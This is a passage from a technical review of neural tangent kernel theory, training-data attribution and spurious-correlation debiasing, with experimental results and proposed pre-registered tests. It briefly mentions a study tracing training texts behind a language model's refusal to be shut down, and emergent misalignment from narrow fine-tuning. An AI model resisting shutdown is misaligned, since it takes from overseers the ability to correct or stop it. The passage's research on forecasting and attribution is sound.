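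Whether a network trains lazily depends on how it scales its output as well as on its width. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 10,000 neurons and multiplies the sum by 1/√10,000, or 0.01. To raise the final output by 1, each neuron has to change its output by only 0.01. If the multiplier is 1/10,000 instead, each neuron has to change its output by 1. In Chizat and colleagues' experiments with two-layer networks, scaling by 1/√width led to lazy training and poor results as the width grew, while scaling by 1/width kept the test error fairly close to zero.

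Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this to deeper networks. They considered every way of scaling the weights, their initial spread and the learning rate by powers of the width. Some choices make the network's values grow without bound, and others keep the network from changing during training. As the width goes to infinity, each remaining choice leads to either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both.

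With the usual default settings, an infinitely wide network's kernel stays fixed during training, because the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrization (μP), a different choice of settings that lets infinitely wide networks learn features. They tested it on Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. In the μP limit, the names of American cities and states separated into groups, while in the NTK limit their positions were essentially random.

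Yang and Hu's result assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. It also implies that a changing kernel does not by itself make a network unpredictable. They can calculate the μP limit without training a finite network, but the calculation has to follow the whole training run step by step, whereas a formula gives the NTK before the first step.

Whether the kernel stays fixed also depends on the network's depth and the size of its initial weights. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, measured the kernels of fully connected networks with different depths, widths and initial weights. When the initial weights were small enough for gradients to shrink from layer to layer, the kernel changed little during training at any depth. When the weights were large enough for gradients to grow, the kernel changed substantially, and more so in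 deeper networks. Its random variation at the start of training also grew exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. The theory holds in the first case, but its use for prediction is limited there because deep networks soon become impossible to train.

A high learning rate can take even an extremely wide network out of the lazy regime. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that found a threshold learning rate, set by the steepest curvature of the loss at the start of training.

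### The same data, opposite answers

Suppose each input carries two signals, c and d, each either +1 or −1. The model receives c once, scaled by 1.5, and d three times, so its input is (1.5c, d, d, d). The training set has two examples: c = d = +1 with the label +1, and c = d = −1 with the label −1. The signals always agree in training, so we can't tell from the data which of them the label depends on. After training, we give the model an input with c = 1 and d = −1.

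The model is linear, f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄. Both training examples impose the same condition, 1.5β₁ + β₂ + β₃ + β₄ = 1, and infinitely many sets of weights satisfy it. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out which one training finds in a diagonal linear network. In this network each weight is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², and all the pᵢ and qᵢ start at the same value α. The tangent kernel is

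K(x, x′) = 4 Σᵢ (pᵢ² + qᵢ²) xᵢxᵢ′

which at the start is the plain product x · x′ multiplied by 8α².

If α is large, small relative changes in the pᵢ and qᵢ are enough to fit the data, so the kernel keeps its shape and training is lazy. The network then reaches the solution with the smallest L2 norm, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. That solution is β = (1.5, 1, 1, 1)/5.25. Its output for the new input is (2.25 − 3)/5.25 ≈ −0.14, which is negative because the three copies of d outweigh the single copy of c.

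If α is close to zero, each pᵢ instead grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to the strength of its feature. Growth is therefore exponential, and the pᵢ for the strongest feature becomes much larger than the others. The network approaches the solution with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. A solution that uses only the first feature requires a weight of 2/3, while one that uses only the copies of d requires weights that add up to 1. The network therefore ends up with β = (2/3, 0, 0, 0), and its output for the new input is +1.

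We can also calculate what happens in between. The theorem of Woodworth and colleagues implies that βᵢ = α²(e^(gvᵢ) − e^(−gvᵢ)), where vᵢ is the feature's strength (1.5 or 1) and g is a number that grows during training until the model fits the examples. The same result gives pᵢ and qᵢ, and therefore the kernel at the end of training, so we can also calculate what kernel regression with that kernel would predict.

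| Starting size α | Network's output on the new input | Prediction from the final kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The initial kernel predicts −0.14 in every row. The network's output changes sign at an α of about 0.23, and below that value the initial kernel's prediction has the wrong sign. The final kernel's predictions are much better, but they overshoot because the network did some of its learning while the kernel was less lopsided.

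Neither regime is better in general. The feature-learning network is right about the new input if the label depends on c, while the lazy network has the right sign if the label depends on d. Woodworth and colleagues show that a small initialization helps when the target uses few of many features, since the L1 solution then needs far fewer examples. The two training examples cannot confirm the assumption that the target uses few features.

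The lazy network's output also depends on the relative sizes of its starting parameters. If those for the first feature start 1.5 times as large as the rest, the output becomes +0.26. It can still be forecast, because the starting parameters are known before training. The feature-learning network's output is also predictable here, but only because a theorem covers this very simple network. Nobody has a comparable formula for a large image classifier or language model.

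### Linearized image classifiers do worse

If practical networks were lazy, their linearizations would perform about as well as the networks themselves. Chizat and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using two common image classifiers made seven or eight times wider than usual. They forced the networks into the lazy regime by multiplying the output by ten million. Test accuracy fell from 89.7 to 61.7 per cent for VGG-11 and from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent for a ResNet.

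This gap overstates the weakness of fixed kernels. The linearized networks reached only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent on their own training data, so training had not fitted them properly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to directions in which the linearized model learns extremely slowly. They cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4 per cent and two methods with fixed features that reached 82.3 and 84.2 per cent, all of which still fall short of ordinary training.

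Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, made a fairer comparison by measuring how fast the error falls as the data increase, since accuracy at one dataset size can favour either method. If the error is proportional to n^(−b) for n training examples, a larger exponent b means faster improvement. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images, using scalings under which the network would become its NTK at infinite width, and trained the kernels with the same optimizer and settings.

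The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the network's own kernel at its starting parameters. Ten times as much data would divide the error by about 2.0 for the network, 1.6 for the infinite-width kernel and 1.5 for the network's own kernel. The network's exponent remained the highest with a learning rate three times higher (0.333) or ten times lower (0.262), and at widths of 16 and 1,024 channels.

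Since the network must turn into its NTK at infinite width, making it wider should eventually make it worse. Vyas and colleagues observed the start of this decline in a network trained on 4,000 images, which first improved with width and then worsened towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. They point out that the equivalence requires the width to be much larger than the number of training examples, while in practice it is nearly always much smaller.

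Canatar and colleagues may have succeeded with shifted digits partly because their networks had more neurons per layer than training images. This is far closer to the conditions of the theory than ordinary training is.

### How the kernel changes during training

Even if the starting kernel predicts poorly, a kernel from early in training might be good enough. Fort and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way for some number of epochs (passes through the training data), then linearized it and continued training the linearized model. Comparing different switching points shows how early in training the kernel becomes good.

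After three or four epochs, the error was already a third or less of that with the starting kernel. When Fort and colleagues switched to the linearized model after 30 to 90 epochs, 15 to 45 per cent of the full run, it roughly matched a network trained in the ordinary way for all 200 epochs. They also found that the kernel changed very fast for the first few epochs and then at a slower, steady speed. When they split the network into two copies at the end of the fast phase and trained them with different random batches, both settled in the same region of low loss, but copies split earlier did not.

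Two details make the match less impressive. Fort and colleagues stopped the linearized training when its test error was lowest, which nobody can do in a real forecast. The linearized model also starts from outputs the network has already learned, so some of its accuracy does not come from the kernel. Vyas and colleagues avoid the second problem by using the kernel alone.

Vyas and colleagues also dispute that the kernel's improvement slows down. If the error halves every time the training time doubles, the curve flattens on an ordinary graph but is a straight line on logarithmic axes. When they plotted their own results on logarithmic axes, the kernel hardly changed for about half an epoch and then improved at a constant rate through most of training. Both groups found that the kernel keeps changing, and Vyas and colleagues consider their results compatible with the measurements of Fort and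 colleagues, so the disagreement is mainly over the choice of axes.

Training on more data also kept improving the kernel. Vyas and colleagues trained the network on between 1,000 and about a million images, extracted each final kernel, and fitted it to just 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images performed better when fitted to those 500. When they instead froze the kernel of a network trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images and fitted it to datasets of different sizes, the scaling exponent was only about 0.1. A forecast based on the kernel from a small training run would therefore be too pessimistic about a large one.

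However, a final kernel fitted to the same data that produced it performed very much like the network. The kernel description is therefore adequate once training is over, at least for the average error on ordinary test images, as it was for the four-feature network with a small α.

The usual measure of kernel change can miss what matters for unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues take the table of similarities among a set of training inputs at two times, treat each table as one long list of numbers, and compute 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists. This kernel distance is 0 if the tables differ only by an overall factor. In the four-feature example, the two training inputs are exact opposites, so their table always has the form

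A × (1, −1; −1, 1)

for some number A. The kernel distance stays at exactly 0 throughout training. But with α = 0.01, the new input's similarity to the first training example, as a share of that example's similarity to itself, goes from −0.14 to 0.86. A researcher who looked only at the training inputs would conclude that the kernel had not changed, and would forecast the wrong sign.

### What the starting kernel can still predict

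A fixed kernel may mispredict how well a network will perform but still correctly predict which tasks will be harder for it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested this by relabelling CIFAR-10 images. They computed the eigenfunctions of each network's starting kernel, which are the patterns that the kernel treats separately, and labelled each image by the sign of a chosen eigenfunction. Each eigenfunction gave a different task, and tasks with smaller eigenvalues were harder for the kernel.

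The tasks became harder for the networks in the same order. A simple quantity, the alignment between kernel and target, captures this order:

alignment = average of f(x) K(x, x′) f(x′) over pairs of inputs

Alignment is high if the kernel assigns high similarity to pairs of inputs with the same label and low similarity to pairs with different labels. In a second series, where the target depended on a single direction in the input, convolutional networks again did better on the tasks with higher alignment.

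But alignment did not predict accuracy. The linearized models clearly outperformed the networks on the eigenfunction tasks but did clearly worse on the single-direction tasks. When the original images were sorted into two groups of five classes, some networks beat their linearizations by a wide margin, mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, the networks could fit the data without moving far from their starting parameters, so the linearization remained a good approximation.

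The networks' disadvantage on the eigenfunction tasks came from feature learning. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that training changes the kernel mainly by increasing its alignment with the training labels, while its alignment with other targets changes much less in relative terms. This speeds up learning but can also fit the kernel to chance patterns in the training set. For one task, they extracted the final kernel of an 18-layer ResNet and trained a linear model with it. This model learned much faster than a linear model using the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, close to the ResNet's.

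The final kernel reproduced both the network's speed and its failure, which supports using it to describe what the network has learned. But a forecast based on the starting kernel would have suggested that the network would do well on this task. The error came from the kernel's change during training, which a fixed-kernel theory leaves out.

These experiments are several years old and used small image classifiers, but the theory is still incomplete. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that solvable models that learn features are an active area of research with no unified framework.

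### Fine-tuning may be a special case

Fixed-kernel forecasts now look most promising for fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite work by Malladi and colleagues (2023) and by Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that language models stay close to the linearized regime during fine-tuning. The relevant kernel is then the pretrained model's tangent kernel, which already reflects what the model learned in pretraining. Developers can compute this kernel before fine-tuning starts.

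The results of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest why this might work. Once a network has learned a task, its kernel is well aligned with that task and with similar ones. Learning a similar task then requires only a small change in the parameters, over which a linear approximation is accurate. The argument is much weaker for fine-tuning on something the model did not learn in pretraining, or for long fine-tuning on a lot of data.

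If the approximation holds, fine-tuning changes the output on any prompt by a weighted sum of that prompt's similarities to the fine-tuning examples, with the same weights for every prompt. Before fine-tuning the model, a developer could solve for the weights once and use them to estimate how the output would change on thousands of other prompts, including prompts quite unlike the fine-tuning data. The developer would still have to supply those prompts and compute their gradients.

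The GPT-2 scores that Zhang and colleagues computed before and after fine-tuning are consistent with this, but they support it only weakly, because neither set of scores predicted the results of retraining well.

A model can also be close to linear on typical prompts but not on all of them. Checking the approximation on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data doesn't show whether it holds on other prompts, just as measuring the four-feature kernel on its two training inputs doesn't show how it behaves on other inputs.

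### A measurement that would settle it

All the accuracy figures above for CIFAR images, and for the dogs and horses, come from test images of the same kind as the training images. They show that the kernel changes and that the change matters for ordinary accuracy, but not whether it spoils a forecast on shifted data. A large change in the kernel can leave its predictions for a given shift unaltered, and a slight one can reverse them. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments, for instance, image networks whose kernels were free to change still compressed their answers to new combinations much as a fixed kernel predicts.

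A decisive test would therefore compare the predictions made from the kernels rather than the kernels themselves. Researchers would choose several shifts in advance, such as new proportions of familiar groups, a new camera and a broken correlation between two features. They would compute the kernel between the training inputs and the shifted inputs at the start of training, at a few points along the way and at the end. They would use each kernel to forecast the network's outputs and error under every shift, and record the forecasts before training any further. They would then finish the training, repeat it with different random starts, and measure how far off each forecast was.

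If forecasts from the starting kernel had the right magnitude, the fixed-kernel theory would be usable despite the evidence that the kernel changes. If they only ranked the shifts correctly, as alignment does for tasks, the theory could still help a developer decide which conditions to test first. If only kernels from late in training gave good forecasts, they would add little, because by then the developer could run the nearly finished network on the same inputs. The forecasts should also beat an alternative that takes little compute, such as an estimate from the confidence of a smaller network trained on the same data.

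For language models, the same test would use the pretrained model's kernel to predict how fine-tuning changes the log-probabilities of chosen replies. Some prompts should share almost nothing with the fine-tuning data, and researchers should report the errors on those prompts separately, because an average over all prompts could hide them.

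## How accurately do attribution scores predict retrained models?

Attribution scores come from the trained network or a record of its training, so they don't depend on a kernel that stays fixed throughout training. They still have to match the results of retraining on changed data. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures this match, ranges from above 0.99 to roughly 0, the level expected by chance. It depends on how much data the researchers removed, how much of the training run they analysed and how noisy training was. Almost all of these tests used queries from the same distribution as the training data.

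### Early doubts

Basu, Pope and Feizi tested influence functions on neural networks in 2020. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and their accuracy varied with the architecture, the regularization and the test point.

In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for why influence functions match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. They found that the functions closely approximate the effect of slightly adjusting the trained network, and an adjusted network can differ from one that never saw the example. Grosse and colleagues checked their language-model scores against the effect of this adjustment.

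Mlodozeniec and colleagues give another reason for the poor results: leave-one-out retraining is very noisy. Suppose removing one example lowers a network's average output by 0.01, while outputs from runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.5. We would need about 20,000 runs on each dataset for the difference to be twice its standard error. With far fewer runs, even a perfect attribution method would seem to fail. *RL-IF* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, and its tests use random sets of 4,096 samples because the effect of a single sample is so hard to detect.

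### Better scores for small networks and fine-tuning

More accurate inverse Hessians have improved influence functions considerably. Wang and colleagues retrained networks on 100 random halves of each dataset and compared the results with the scores from their method, ASTRA. The LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The gain over EK-FAC was especially large for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. This is because EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions about convolutional layers. These tests all remove half the data, which is a far larger change than the small reweighting that influence functions describe.

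Ilyas and Engstrom claim that MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run, predicts the results of retraining almost exactly by standard metrics. Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy as an upper bound for their own methods, which need less computation. They removed random parts of the training data and retrained 300 models with the same random choices as in the original run. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from a collection of simple stories, it was above 0.99 at both levels. This fits the earlier suggestion that language models stay nearly linear during fine-tuning.

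SPELL, using 100 backward passes instead of MAGIC's 500, reached an LDS of only 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories when 1 per cent of the data was removed.

The paper's other method, MAGE, recovered the CIFAR-10 scores with a relative error of only 0.16 using the same number of passes, but its LDS was lower, at 0.34. A method can therefore have a small total error and still rank the retrained models badly for most queries, so a developer who cares about a few unusual queries should check those separately.

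### Long training runs

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models that learn arithmetic from scratch. They first tried to differentiate through a full 30,518-step training run of a model with 86 million parameters. The derivative that MAGIC carries backwards through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, enough to multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰ over the run, and 44.7 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. When they capped the derivative, every score was finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two random starts. With 12 retrained subsets per start, neither value was distinguishable from chance.

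Predictions were much more accurate over short stretches of training. The researchers loaded a checkpoint, trained for 100 more steps, and predicted the effect of leaving out 1 per cent of the data used in those steps. For a model with 152 million parameters, the median LDS was at least 0.99 in three of these 100-step windows. It was 0.86 in a fourth, which began when the model was just starting to solve the test problems. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 in a 400-step window, but the batches were also smaller, so the window's length may not be the only cause. Even accurate predictions for a window cover only the data used in it, not the data the model learned from earlier.

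| Method | Model and data | Data removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA, averaged over models | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Random half | 0.6 |
| MAGIC, full run | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1 per cent | 0.91 |
| MAGIC, full run | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 5 per cent | 0.78 |
| MAGIC, fine-tuning only | 92-million-parameter language model, stories | 1 or 5 per cent | Above 0.99 |
| MAGIC, 100 steps | 152-million-parameter language model, web text and arithmetic | 1 per cent | 0.86 to above 0.99 |
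| MAGIC, full run with capped derivative | 86-million-parameter language model, web text and arithmetic | Random subsets | 0.17 and 0.22 |

The ASTRA row is not directly comparable with the others because ASTRA was tested on predicting the average over many runs after a large change, while MAGIC was tested on predicting one particular run after a small change.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, investigated why methods that follow the training run make errors. They removed one example from a single training step, continued the run and compared the result with the prediction. One large, avoidable error arose because existing formulas assumed plain stochastic gradient descent, although most developers train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, at the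 lowest learning rate they tried, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.33 to 0.67.

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of removing an example as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. The table gives the rank correlations for the corrected formula.

| Model and data | Highest learning rate | Lowest learning rate |
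|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The predictions are most accurate when each training step changes the model least. Lowering the learning rate makes the steps smaller, but the model may then learn too little. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the prediction error that requires no retraining, and its correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A forecaster could use it to flag the less reliable scores.

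### Two runs on the same data

Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices), batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings from different runs were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. MAGIC's scores can therefore be almost perfect for one run and still poorly predict which individual blocks will matter in another.

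One solution is to predict the average over many runs. But researchers can only estimate that average from a limited number of runs, and the remaining noise lowers the measured accuracy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated by how much. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same data, divided by the variance that comes from changing the data. If researchers average R runs for each subset, even a perfect method will only reach a correlation of

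1 / √(1 + λ/R)

For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the median λ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For the language model BERT, fine-tuned on questions and answers, λ was 0.19, and a perfect method would score 0.92 and 0.98. A moderate LDS on CIFAR-10 may be due as much to noise as to bad attribution. Vary and colleagues can estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their method reproduced the standard five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

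*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) found that, on CIFAR-10, every method was more accurate when the set of training examples under study was smaller. This is likely because each example then has a larger effect relative to the noise.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues try to predict the whole distribution of a retrained model's outputs. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, then estimated how its outputs would be distributed if they removed part of the training data. The predicted distribution was closer to the outputs of retrained networks than the original distribution was. On MNIST, they found training images whose removal would make the results more consistent between runs, and retraining confirmed this. The standard LDS evaluates only predictions of the average, so they propose versions that also evaluate predictions of other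 properties, such as the variance.

Random variation matters more for unfamiliar inputs, because training constrains a network mainly where it has data. In the six-neuron network of Guo and colleagues, training never adjusts a₆, the output weight of the neuron that fires only above x = 2. If two trained networks differ only in a₆, which is 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, they have the same accuracy on any test with inputs below 2, but their outputs differ by 0.1 at x = 2.1 and by 8 at x = 10.

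An average can hide this kind of disagreement. If half the runs output 1 on a shifted input and the other half output −1, the average is 0, although no network outputs 0. Removing some data might change the proportions to 80 and 20 per cent. A developer would want to know the chance of getting each kind of network, but could not tell from the average alone that there are two kinds.

Accuracy on ordinary queries also may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Influence functions ignore directions in which the loss is flat. This did no harm in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' tests, because they found that their queries hardly depended on those directions. A query far from the training data can depend on them strongly, as in the six-neuron network. The λ values above don't measure the size of this problem, because Vary and colleagues computed them on ordinary test data.

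### Small and large changes to the data

We would expect MAGIC's lower score on CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent of the data removed, because the method extends a slope in a straight line. But tests that remove examples at random can miss prediction errors that appear when particular groups are removed. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds if it has seen at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. The four groups play equivalent roles, so a fair additive method gives them equal scores. It therefore predicts that removing groups 1 and 3 has the same effect as removing groups 1 and 2, but the model succeeds in the first case and fails in the second.

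Lee and colleagues observed a large group effect. Their arithmetic data had four families: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and computer code. Worked examples and single facts supplied more than twice their share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of blocks. But their average scores were close to zero, so adding up the scores would suggest that deleting either family would have little effect.

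The researchers then deleted each family in turn and trained for eight passes through the remaining data. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. Without single facts it solved 126, without code 139 and without the procedures in words about 144. The families' shares of the extreme scores correctly ranked the four deletions by how much they hurt performance, but with four families a correct ranking would occur by chance one time in 24. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the format.

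Each family's share of extreme scores was similar from run to run, but the rankings of individual blocks differed. It may therefore be easier to predict which kinds of data matter than which documents do.

### From small models to large ones

If data had similar effects at every scale, developers could avoid much of this difficulty by retraining a small model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj et al., 2025) compared models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, trained on the same range of training distributions. The large models took 175 times as much computation. Across these distributions, the small models' test losses correlated strongly with those of the large models on several test sets, including reading questions, sentence completion and parts of the Pile, a large collection of text. The strength of the correlation depended on the test set and the size of the small model.

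Grosse and colleagues found very different influential texts for the shutdown refusal in their smallest and largest models. This is compatible with the results of Khaddaj and colleagues, who compared losses over whole test sets after broad changes to the training data, whereas Grosse and colleagues looked for the individual texts behind one reply. A small model can help a developer choose between two mixtures of data even if it hasn't learned the themes that shape a larger model's answers.

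*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes a scoring model, AirRep, that is trained only on data generated with a language model of half a billion parameters and then applied to models with up to 7 billion. The queries in its retraining tests come from the test sets of the same datasets, so these tests provide little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar inputs.

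### Retraining tests with shifted queries

Most benchmarks have this limitation. Wang et al., Chen et al., and Vary et al. all took their queries from held-out parts of the datasets they trained on.

The arithmetic experiments are a clear exception. The training problems used several orders of operations, including multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. All the queries used the missing order, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and then multiplying by 3. In the first 100-step window, attribution already predicted how the data would affect the loss on the new order, with an LDS of at least 0.99, although the model had not yet solved any of the 200 test problems.

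However, this shift is mild, since the operations, number ranges and format were all familiar, and the 152-million-parameter model eventually solved every test problem. Lee and colleagues also found that their models failed on larger numbers. None got more than 0.5 per cent of additions and subtractions right when the number to add or subtract had three digits. They did not use these problems as attribution queries, though a developer would most want to foresee this kind of failure.

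The effects in the first window were also tiny. Removing 1 per cent of the data typically changed the loss by 0.08 per cent. Ranking such small changes correctly is impressive, but it falls far short of predicting whether the model will acquire a skill.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests another mild shift. Its method, TIDE, learns to imitate a slower attribution method using only training images, and is then tested on images that a model has generated. TIDE was nearly as accurate as the slower method. But an image generator is trained to match its training data, so its output is a weak test of unfamiliar inputs. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misbehaviour, provide a larger shift.

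### Recording the forecasts before retraining

Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models would suit a stricter test because they are small and the researchers know exactly what is in the synthetic part of the training data. A research team could choose three sets of queries: problems of the kinds used in training, problems with the missing order, and problems with larger numbers. It would also choose in advance which training data to delete, including random samples, whole families and the blocks with the highest scores.

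Before retraining, the team would publish a forecast for every combination of queries and deletion. Each forecast would give the expected change in the loss and in the number of correct answers, and the expected spread between runs. Attribution methods have many settings, such as the damping, the window length and the cap on the derivative, and publishing first would prevent anyone from choosing them to fit the results.

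The team would then retrain several times for each deletion, both with the original random choices and with new ones, and check whether the forecasts got the size of the effects right as well as their order. To be useful, the scores should give more accurate forecasts than either assuming no change or retraining a smaller model without the same data.

The most informative result would be the difference in accuracy between ordinary and shifted queries, since both sets would use the same retrained models. The team would have to estimate the noise separately for each set, because runs might disagree more on the shifted queries, which could make an accurate method seem inaccurate.

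## Can attribution locate the examples behind spurious-correlation failures?

Most retraining tests use ordinary queries, but research on spurious correlations starts with inputs a network gets wrong. Researchers use attribution scores to find the training examples responsible, remove them and retrain. If the network then does better on those inputs, the scores have correctly predicted an effect on shifted data. It is harder to show that researchers could have used the scores to find the failing inputs in advance.

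### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land, so the background usually predicts the label. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

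Label and background together divide the images into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the network does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (share of images in g classified correctly)

After ordinary training, a 50-layer ResNet correctly classified 97.3 per cent of new images from the training distribution, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of the training images, so failures on them hardly affect the average.

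If a shift changes only the proportions of the four groups, the new accuracy is a weighted average of the four group accuracies and can't fall below the lowest one. This applies to photos from a region where waterbirds often stand on land, but not to photos taken on city streets, which belong to none of the groups.

The network also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so its training errors did not reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise reports that networks often fitted the minority groups perfectly in training but failed on them later, and that choosing settings by ordinary validation accuracy did not stop them relying on the shortcut.

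### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang had already tried to trace such a failure in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They used a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a deep network, to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training set had about 20,000 patients, with 127 features each. Only 24 were children under ten, and three of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four, three of them readmitted. The model trained on the remaining patients misclassified many children in the test set.

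They picked one misclassified child at random and calculated the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children in the training set each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The three who were readmitted pushed the model towards its mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed this, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child.

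Attribution revealed the imbalance better than inspecting the model's parameters did, but a simple table of readmissions by age would also have shown it. Koh and Liang had deliberately introduced the mismatch, and they started from a child whose outcome the model predicted wrongly. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) repeated the experiment with a different kind of model and patients in their forties, again with a deliberately introduced mismatch.

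### Removing the examples that hurt the worst group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, turned the idea into a procedure for deep networks:

1. Take a validation set with group labels. The query for each image is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class.
2. Use TRAK to score every training example for every query. Averaging the scores over the validation images in group g gives τ(g)ᵢ, the estimated effect of training example i on that group.
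3. Combine the groups into one score, Aᵢ = Σ w(g) τ(g)ᵢ. The weight w(g) is proportional to e raised to the network's average loss on group g, so groups with a high loss count for more.
4. Remove every training example with a negative Aᵢ.
5. Retrain on the rest and measure worst-group accuracy on test images.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, which give them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A training image that raises the first group's query by 0.02 and lowers the second's by 0.01 gets a score of 0.27 · 0.02 − 0.73 · 0.01 ≈ −0.002, so D3M removes it. With equal weights, the score would be +0.005 and D3M would keep the image.

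In CelebA-Age, one of the tests of D3M, a network sorts celebrity photographs into "young" and "old". The training set has about 40,000 images of young women and old men but only 10,000 of young men and old women. Balancing the groups by deletion would mean discarding 30,000 images. D3M removed about 10,000 and raised worst-group accuracy more than balancing did.

Many images in the subgroups with the most negative scores, such as young people with grey hair, had wrong labels. Some of D3M's gain may therefore come from removing mislabelled images rather than from weakening the link between age and gender. Deleting the five worst subgroups raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7 to 68.4 per cent, compared with 75.6 per cent for D3M, so the individual scores contained information that the subgroup descriptions did not.

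### Comparison with cheaper methods

Jain and colleagues compared D3M with several alternatives. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network once, then trains again with extra copies of the examples the first network got wrong. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps a trained network's features and fits new final layers on balanced validation data. Group reweighting draws each group equally often in training, and subsampling cuts every group to the same size. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss of the worst group. Auto-D3M, a version of D3M, infers the groups from the scores. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In CelebA-Blond, gender is a spurious cue for hair colour, and in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, negation words are a spurious cue for contradiction.

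| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
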